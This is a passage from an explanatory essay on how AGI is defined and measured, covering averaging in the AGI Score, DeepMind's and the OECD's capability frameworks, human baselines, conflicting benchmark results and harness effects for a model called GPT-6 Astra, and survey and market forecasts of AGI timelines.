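s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten results, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. At p = 0 it can't be calculated directly, so the geometric mean is used instead. As p falls, low results reduce M(p) more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. He starts from 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, probably because he took the figure from an earlier version of the paper, but the difference has little effect on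 the score.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's score (average over the range) | 7 | 24 |

A system that scored 57 on all ten abilities would get 57 at every value of p, so GPT-5's fall from 58 to 24 is a fair sign of how uneven its abilities are. The 24 itself is much harder to defend because it depends on the chosen floor. Fourati's results correspond to a floor of 0.0001 on the 100-point scale, and a floor of 1 would give about 36. The score also responds oddly to progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0 to 30, and reports that its score would rise substantially. The geometric mean, for example, would rise from about 15 to about 54, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to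 60.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model solved about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its result of roughly 6% on another difficult reasoning test. This evidence is thin because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities, and another pair of tests could have matched less well or better.

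Averaging causes the same problem within each ability. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs with half marks for finding rules in patterns and none for adapting to feedback. Fourati recalculates the reasoning score with geometric means and gets 19 or 5, depending on whether he weights the parts. The way the list divides the mind into abilities also implicitly weights the total. Three of the ten abilities in the AGI Score are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 is weak at all of them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted them as one ability, GPT-5's total would be 65.

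No average is correct for every purpose. A strict average makes sense if a job needs all ten abilities in sequence, because the weakest one limits the result. Weaknesses matter less if a company can give the memory work to a database and the talking to a person. An insurer that wants a system to draft letters has no reason to mark it down for a poor sense of rhythm, which is part of the auditory score. Fourati himself concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

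### DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues' framework from March 2026 doesn't include a total score. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the others. The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it alongside every faculty.

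Testers would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the testers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages form the system's capability profile. Each should come with a margin of uncertainty, partly because the same system can give very different answers to the same question.

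This is a better design than a total for deciding what to use a system for, but it still involves averaging. Memory, for example, covers general facts, particular events, skills and remembering to do something later. A model may know more facts than any person but be unable to recall yesterday's meeting, and somebody still has to combine the two into one result for memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge many ways to do this and suggest statistical models as a possible improvement on simple averages.

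The profile can also set a higher bar than it seems to. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. But few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The actual share is larger because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others. Even so, such a system would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with.

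So far the framework is mostly a plan. It has a list of faculties and a testing procedure, and useful public tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, although developers may have trained on some of them. The largest gaps were in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they also opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five. The contest has produced some, including the winning entry on executive functions described in a competitor's account, zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, but a contest entry falls far short of a private, audited set of tests for all ten faculties. The framework paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real one, and it reports no results from a human sample.

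Burnell and colleagues don't think even a finished profile would be enough to decide whether to buy a system. They think a weakness in planning would probably hurt a system on long tasks, but say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work, which for the insurer means real claims files.

### The OECD's separate scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also grades abilities separately. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in trial form in June 2025, consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 is meant to describe AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives ratings as of November 2024.

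| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised planning and logic programs |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
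| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots |

Each rating describes the best technology in its own field, so no single system has the full set of ratings. The 3 for creativity, for instance, is based on AlphaZero, while large language models are typically at level 2. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That would work only if one system had to reach level 5 on every scale, because otherwise nine specialized systems could meet the benchmark together.

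A level 3 also doesn't mean that AI is halfway to human ability. The OECD's experts put past achievements in the lower levels and unsolved problems in the upper ones, and the OECD says this is why every rating came out at 2 or 3. The levels aren't aligned across scales either. Language models are known to make up facts, and the knowledge scale puts solving this problem at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge, which bears on the same problem, at level 3. The rule for awarding a level also differs between chapters. The ratings chapter requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described, but the methods chapter refers to "all aspects".

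The OECD is open about much of how it made its scales. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped to develop them, and experts used their judgement where no good test existed, as with social interaction and creativity. The ratings predate the reasoning models of 2025, and the OECD planned a first update for early 2026. The scales' main advantage over the AGI Score is that they describe abilities in words. A school inspector can read what level 2 vision or level 3 language means and disagree with it, which is hard to do with a score of 57%.

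*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's ratings on these scales with the abilities that each occupation requires. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of work that involves judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility. A claims department does both kinds of work, so the finding is relevant to it, but the size of a gap is hard to interpret because the scales are ordinal.

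### Who is the human in the comparison?

These schemes all measure AI against people, but they use different people.

| Scheme | Human baseline | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the relevant skill | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or better than everyone |
| AGI Score | A well-educated adult | Fixed pass marks |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling | Percentage of the sample outperformed |
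| OECD indicators | Average people on some scales, experts on others | Written descriptions of five levels |

Suppose that one in ten adults with upper secondary schooling can still do calculus, and that an AI system solves as many problems as the median person in that tenth. In DeepMind's 2026 framework, the system outperforms the 90% who can't do calculus and half of the rest, which puts it at the 95th percentile. Levels of AGI compares it only with people who have the skill, so there it is at the 50th percentile and counts as Competent, the second of five levels. The AGI Score would give it full marks, half marks or nothing for calculus, depending on which pass marks it reached. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same system as better than 95% of adults or as average.

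The baseline matters most for specialised skills, where people differ widely, and those are the skills that companies pay for. It matters much less for abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, GPT-5's score of zero for remembering yesterday's conversation would put it near the bottom of any group of healthy adults, whatever their schooling.

The labels can also make a baseline sound less demanding than it is. "Well-educated adult" suggests a typical graduate, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every ability they test. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil in roughly the top 20% of those who take it, and few adults could match that in two sciences years after leaving school. A typical graduate would probably score below 100% and so fall short of general intelligence by this definition. Burnell and colleagues criticise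 existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including the AGI Score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Level 5, the top of the OECD's scales, is supposed to mean equivalence with people, but its full wording sets a standard no person could meet. A level 5 system can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data and has "unlimited, adaptive social memory". A government that waited for level 5 on all nine scales before treating AI as human-level would be waiting for AI well beyond human level.

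### Does a theory about people apply to machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ in mental ability. Psychologists distinguish reasoning from memory because some people are better at one than the other, and they speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the rest. We can't infer from either pattern how abilities are related in a machine.

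A total score is reasonably reliable for people because those who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so almost any sensible set of weights will rank them in much the same order. But the total for a system that scores 100 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage depends heavily on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that theirs are only one reasonable choice among many.

AI models show a pattern similar to the human one when researchers compare many of them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated models like people taking a set of tests. Among 19 models with results on five common benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% across 591 models. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that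 the general factor is stronger in AI models than in people.

Much of the correlation between benchmark scores has a simpler explanation. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Models resemble those children more than they resemble a random sample of adults. Developers build each model to improve on its predecessors, so later models tend to do better on every benchmark. Models also learn from overlapping text, and laboratories train them towards well-known benchmarks. Krakauer, who points out all of these differences, also found that the general factor weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when laboratories began to build systems specialised in reasoning. The second figure comes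 from just four models, so it is only weak evidence of a decline.

Another limitation of factor analysis is that it can detect an ability only if test-takers differ in it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and if every model did, the analysis would miss that ability. A theory of machine intelligence built the way psychologists built theories of human intelligence could therefore leave out what Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

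The human categories may not suit machines. Hendrycks and colleagues mark down a model that relies on a very long prompt to make up for poor long-term memory, because they regard this as a workaround that hides a defect. Burnell and colleagues prefer to measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time, because the division into short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not be relevant to AI. A model that keeps good notes would fare very differently under the two approaches. Machines also have abilities with no human counterpart, such as taking in text directly without seeing it, and Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their list as more appear.

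The theory can still serve as a checklist. Anyone who claims that a system matches people in all areas should have to test it on the full range of human abilities, however it performs them, and a century of research on those abilities is a sensible source for that list. As with the bar exam, though, we can infer less from a machine's good mark than from a person's. GPT-5 got full marks for science even though it could not have remembered taking the exam the next day.

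## Do different measures agree about the same system?

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether different measures agree, because many people judged it around the same time. In September 2026, the head of Nvidia called it AGI, a consultancy placed it at the lowest of four AGI stages, and the organisation behind its most quoted score declined to call it AGI.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw,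 according to TechSpot.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) credits Brockman with a definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but nobody can test that as it stands. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the definition refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

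Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and his post promised that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online next. As The Next Web notes, that doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's own leaders didn't agree either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call Astra AGI, collects three answers they gave within ten days. Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company 80% of the way to AGI, and Brockman thought AGI had arrived. Chen's percentage is a simple AGI scale with no stated unit.

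The critics objected mainly to the missing evidence. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the AGI Score, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that somebody would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had pointed to Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

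Forrester, a consultancy, did have written criteria, published a year earlier. It defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Its analysts put Astra at stage one of four, "competent" AGI. They were impressed that Astra wrote its own software libraries during a test, though they noted that it collaborates poorly and loses what it has learned when the session ends. But Forrester's stage one is for systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires autonomy across domains. Such a system wouldn't count as AGI under most of the other schemes.

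### Which of the proposed tests has Astra passed?

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence going back to Alan Turing. It found no generally accepted test, and many that Astra had never taken. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain. For both, the Society's table includes only evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests need a robot. The coffee test, for example, involves making coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra hasn't taken that test, and definitions that limit AGI to mental work, like the one Morris and colleagues use, don't require it.

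The most detailed list comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he was last Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, sets out ten tasks. The two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide.

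| Task | Nearest published evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | None |
| Do the same for a new novel | Full marks for finding items in very long texts, which doesn't require interpreting them |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | None |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, but on small abstract games |
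| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a legal software company that tried it early |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 57.9% and 74.1% on two tests of other programming work |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | None |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | None |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little human help | Contributions to open mathematical problems |
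| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | One very hard proof; the bet requires 20 out of 20 |

There is no result for most of these tasks. On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra looks closest on games and proofs. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proposed proof, and Astra put it into checkable form. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined work of several.

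The bet has sensible rules about what counts as failure. The judges are to ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for instance a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks, so AI doesn't fail a task just because no company has attempted it. The rules also allow some tailoring to each task, as long as the successes don't come from ten completely separate systems.

Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and the breakdown of the tasks by difficulty supports this. Marcus and Brundage themselves say that four of the ten suit ordinary adults, two need experts, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that passed all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the hardest group for Brundage to win the bet, and hardly any human could do that. Failure would therefore be weak evidence against generality, although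 success would be strong evidence for it, as both men say.

### Why do Astra's scores range from 41% to 98%?

Astra's published results vary widely across the tests it did take. The table gives some of the percentages OpenAI published at launch, next to the best score it listed for any other model.

| Test | What it asks for | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 | 87.8 |
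| OSWorld 2.0 | Carrying out tasks on a computer, with partial credit | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| AutomationBench | Office processes with many steps | 41.4 | 31.4 |

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What Counts as AGI Really Arriving?"), 吴 (2026) concludes from these numbers that Astra approaches or exceeds human ability when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but still fails often when the process is long and the goal vague. This is probably right, and it fits the doubts about Astra's office work.

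The percentages alone don't prove it, though. Each test's designers decided how hard to make it, so 41.4% on AutomationBench and 97.6% on another test can't be compared directly. OpenAI's table doesn't give human scores for these tests, so it doesn't show whether Astra's 41.4% is close to what experienced office workers would get or far below it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. Results on a single test can also vary widely with how reliable a system has to be. Huxiu's essay reports that the length of task Astra can do alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

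Comparing two models on the same two tests controls for differences in the tests' difficulty, and the results still disagree. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored nearly the same, at 74.1% and 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 57.9%, about three times Gemini's 19.1%. A company choosing between them for its programmers could consider them interchangeable or strongly prefer Astra, depending on which test it used.

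Composite scores, which combine many tests, also disagree about Astra, the model that Huang called AGI. Astra came fourth of six models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which OpenAI included in its launch table. It scored 61.2, behind three versions of Anthropic's Claude, the best of which scored 65.7. The Epoch Capabilities Index ranked Astra first, according to MindStudio.

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of paid work from many occupations, and it comes closer than most benchmarks to the Charter's definition of AGI. EconoTimes (2026) found that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for its model Astra, so it is unclear whether Astra meets the company's own economic standard.

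### The harness effect

Astra got two very different scores on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test puts an AI system into a series of simple turn-based games that it has never seen. The system isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore to work out what to achieve, and then achieve it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

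ARC Prize bases the percentage on both how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score.

The standard harness is minimal and treats every company's models alike. A model can carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep, but it loses its hidden reasoning after each request. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long, which removes most of the handicap of relying on notes alone.

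ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points to Astra's score with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with OpenAI's adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, highlights that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. That run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because the model needed less work to solve each game.

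The two harnesses also produced a misleading comparison. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's different set-up. Constantin admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage repeated the pair. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI had run Sol with its reasoning kept and its older history condensed, according to Agentpedia, and Noqta reports that the score rose to 38.3%. Astra led Sol by about 55 points when both used the standard harness and about 62 when both used OpenAI's settings, compared with 92 in the published table.

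The gap persisted in the next version. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), were 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. The standard score had risen by nearly eight points since September, but anyone following only the adapted score would have missed the gain because that score was already close to 100%.

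### Should the grade go to the model or to the whole system?

吴 describes the 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and the 99.9% as the ability of a complete, specially optimised system. Both results are real, and 吴 doesn't consider the adapter cheating, because nobody uses a bare model in practice. OpenAI similarly says in its footnote that the settings match real use better and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

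There is a good argument for grading the whole system, meaning the model and the software around it, when the comparison is with people. The first-time players in ARC Prize's baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model that loses its reasoning between moves has a disadvantage that no human player had, so it would be odd to call its score a measure of its intelligence. Every score measures some combination of model and software, including scores from the standard harness, which gives the model a way to keep notes.

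The counterargument is that a harness can contain the skill the test is meant to measure. If engineers wrote the rules of each game into the software, a high score would show how clever the engineers were. This is Chollet's objection to the chess program. Judging by its description, OpenAI's adapter doesn't do this, because it preserves the model's train of thought, which is useful for almost any task. A fairly simple check would be to run the same adapter, unchanged, on games and office tasks its designers never considered, and see whether scores rise there too.

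The choice of harness depends on what the grade is for. A researcher comparing models from different companies needs a common harness. A regulator who wants to know the most a model could do should use the best harness available, though the result is only a minimum, since someone may later build a better one. The insurance company should grade the exact system it plans to install. Its software supplier might connect Astra in a way that keeps or discards the model's reasoning, and on this evidence that could matter more than which model the company buys. ARC Prize publishes both scores, which serves all three as long as people who quote a score also say which harness produced it. They should also check the date, because Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

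### What happens to a level when its test wears out?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model it tested scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in Research & Development World. Less than six months later, Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's adapter, and by November its successor had reached 100%. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

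A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good systems from better ones. The first version of ARC is saturated. In OpenAI's table, Astra and four other leading models all score between 97.5% and 98.5% on it, which is too close to choose between them. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is also saturated depends on the harness. Brockman announced on launch day that it was, but a model that scores 70.3% in the standard set-up still has plenty of room to improve.

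Suppose the insurance company's directors had decided in April 2026 to rate an AI system "level 4", and let it settle small claims unsupervised, once it scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. No system could score even 1% then, so the threshold would probably have seemed safely distant. By September, Astra had passed it with one harness and missed it by 27 points with the other. The directors would have learned nothing from either score about how well Astra settles claims.

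If the directors left the threshold where it is, every new leading model would soon be at level 4, and the level would no longer distinguish between them. If they moved it to a harder test, a system at level 4 in 2027 would have shown something different from one at level 4 in 2026, and the two ratings would not be comparable. The "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues proposed has the same problem, because each added task changes what the level means. The meaning of a score can change even within a single benchmark. ARC Prize has altered ARC-AGI-3's human baseline, so full marks now mean matching the efficiency of the median player instead of an unusually efficient one.

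For ARC Prize, none of this is a failure. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its tests to measure whatever gap remains between current AI and that ability. When models close the gap on one test, ARC Prize builds another. This is a sensible way to do research, but it means a high score shows only that this particular test no longer detects the gap.

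NASA's top level doesn't lose its meaning in the same way, because a fuel cell that has flown successful missions has done the job the level is about, however many other parts have done it too. A benchmark is a small sample of tasks used to measure a much larger ability, and a system can improve on the sample without improving equally on the rest. It isn't clear that this happened with Astra. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That looks like a real ability to learn. Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds such symbolic models, was impressed too. But he thinks nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

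### Does the disagreement mean that AGI has not arrived?

Huxiu's essay argues that the disagreement itself shows Astra is not AGI, because the dispute would have ended if a model had really reached AGI, whereas six representative evaluations of Astra point to six different conclusions. The argument has some merit. A system that equalled people at everything would do well on any fair test, so its admirers wouldn't need to choose a favourable one. If Astra does worse than people on even one such test, it falls short of the strictest definitions of AGI. But it could still meet a looser definition, and people can keep arguing about what counts as AGI even after they agree on the facts.

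Alternatively, the measures may track different things, as Aguilera Briones concluded about three of the main proposals. The researchers Musser interviewed after the launch also judge AGI by different criteria. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived when models mastered language, years before Astra. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness expects a truly intelligent system to learn far better than people do from far less reading, which rules out any system that has to be trained on the internet. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. They could all accept Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so another benchmark would not settle the disagreement.

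Each explanation probably accounts for part of the disagreement, and experiments could show how much. If the tests measure a single ability imprecisely, longer tests and repeated runs should bring their rankings closer together. If they measure different abilities, the disagreements should persist, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would still match Astra on DeepSWE and lose badly to it on Terminal-Bench. The models compared should come from about the same date, so that general progress doesn't make unrelated abilities look connected.

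Giving the same few hundred people AutomationBench, OSWorld and ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions as Astra would show which of its low scores are low by human standards and which are due to a hard test. Researchers could also run AutomationBench with and without the provider adapter. A much higher score with the adapter would suggest that poor memory between steps had held Astra back in both the games and the office work, and that two measures which seemed to disagree were partly measuring the same weakness.

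On Huxiu's reading, the measures disagree because AI isn't general yet, so they should converge as AI improves, until some future model equals skilled people on all of them. If that happens and Bach still withholds the word because the model had to train on the whole internet first, the remaining disagreement would be about the definition.

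## How much do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

The insurance company's directors might not care what counts as AGI if someone could tell them when AI will be able to do most of their company's work. The many published dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Two dates from one survey

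In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of the people they contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could be skewed if those who replied had unusual views.

For one question, 1,714 people forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the other, 774 people forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by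 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The surveys have shown a gap since the series began in 2016. Respondents that year expected machines to master all tasks by about 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they expected full automation of labour in 122 years, or about 2138.

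Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest several possible reasons. Respondents may associate occupations with physical work more than they do tasks, or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. These examples may have made respondents more cautious, because it is easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to replacing "every task". Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs, where AI has since made some of its most striking progress.

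The wording of the question affected forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. For machines that do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight.

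The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so both forecasts had moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found the same shift across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, although its size varied greatly with the definition.

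### Forecasts with a written test

The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, both opened in 2020 and each with a list of tests. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the harder list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, reproduces the criteria. A single unified system must:

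- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, with judges who are trying to catch it out
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari when connected to a suitable robot
- average at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

This is much easier to judge than "every task", but the date now depends on when a system can assemble the model car. The question would stay open if a system could do every desk job at the insurance company but couldn't put the car together, and a system that passed all four tests might still be unable to settle a disputed claim. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a Manifold market, raises the concern that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might pass. The market's few traders put the chance that the test is too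 weak at 76%.

In February 2025, the median forecast for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 2026, while Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in April 2030. By October 2025, the two dates on Barnett's question page were August 2027 and October 2033, so the general AI forecast had moved three and a half years later in about eight months. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki shows that it had moved earlier again, to September 2032, by mid-March 2026. All these forecasts predate Astra, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters expect in late 2026.

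Traders also disputed how to decide whether weakly general AI had arrived. Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus forecast was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it because a single system would have to meet all the criteria, including one based on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Another objected to the market's extra condition that "industry experts" agree, arguing that such experts are biased.

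Comparing forecasts can also mislead when they give different types of date. Manifold's copy of the harder question gave an expected year of about 2036 in April 2026, compared with a median of September 2032 on Metaculus. Different people made the two forecasts, but an expected year is also an average, which a small chance of a very late arrival can push later than the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used a third type of date in the title of their widely read scenario, *AI 2027* (2025). They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

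Some AGI forecasts include no test of whether they came true. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Scored?") that Benaich scores his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear how he could score the AGI prediction.

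### Do forecasters disagree about the words or the facts?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting events), has one of the more careful definitions of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour to count as AGI. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

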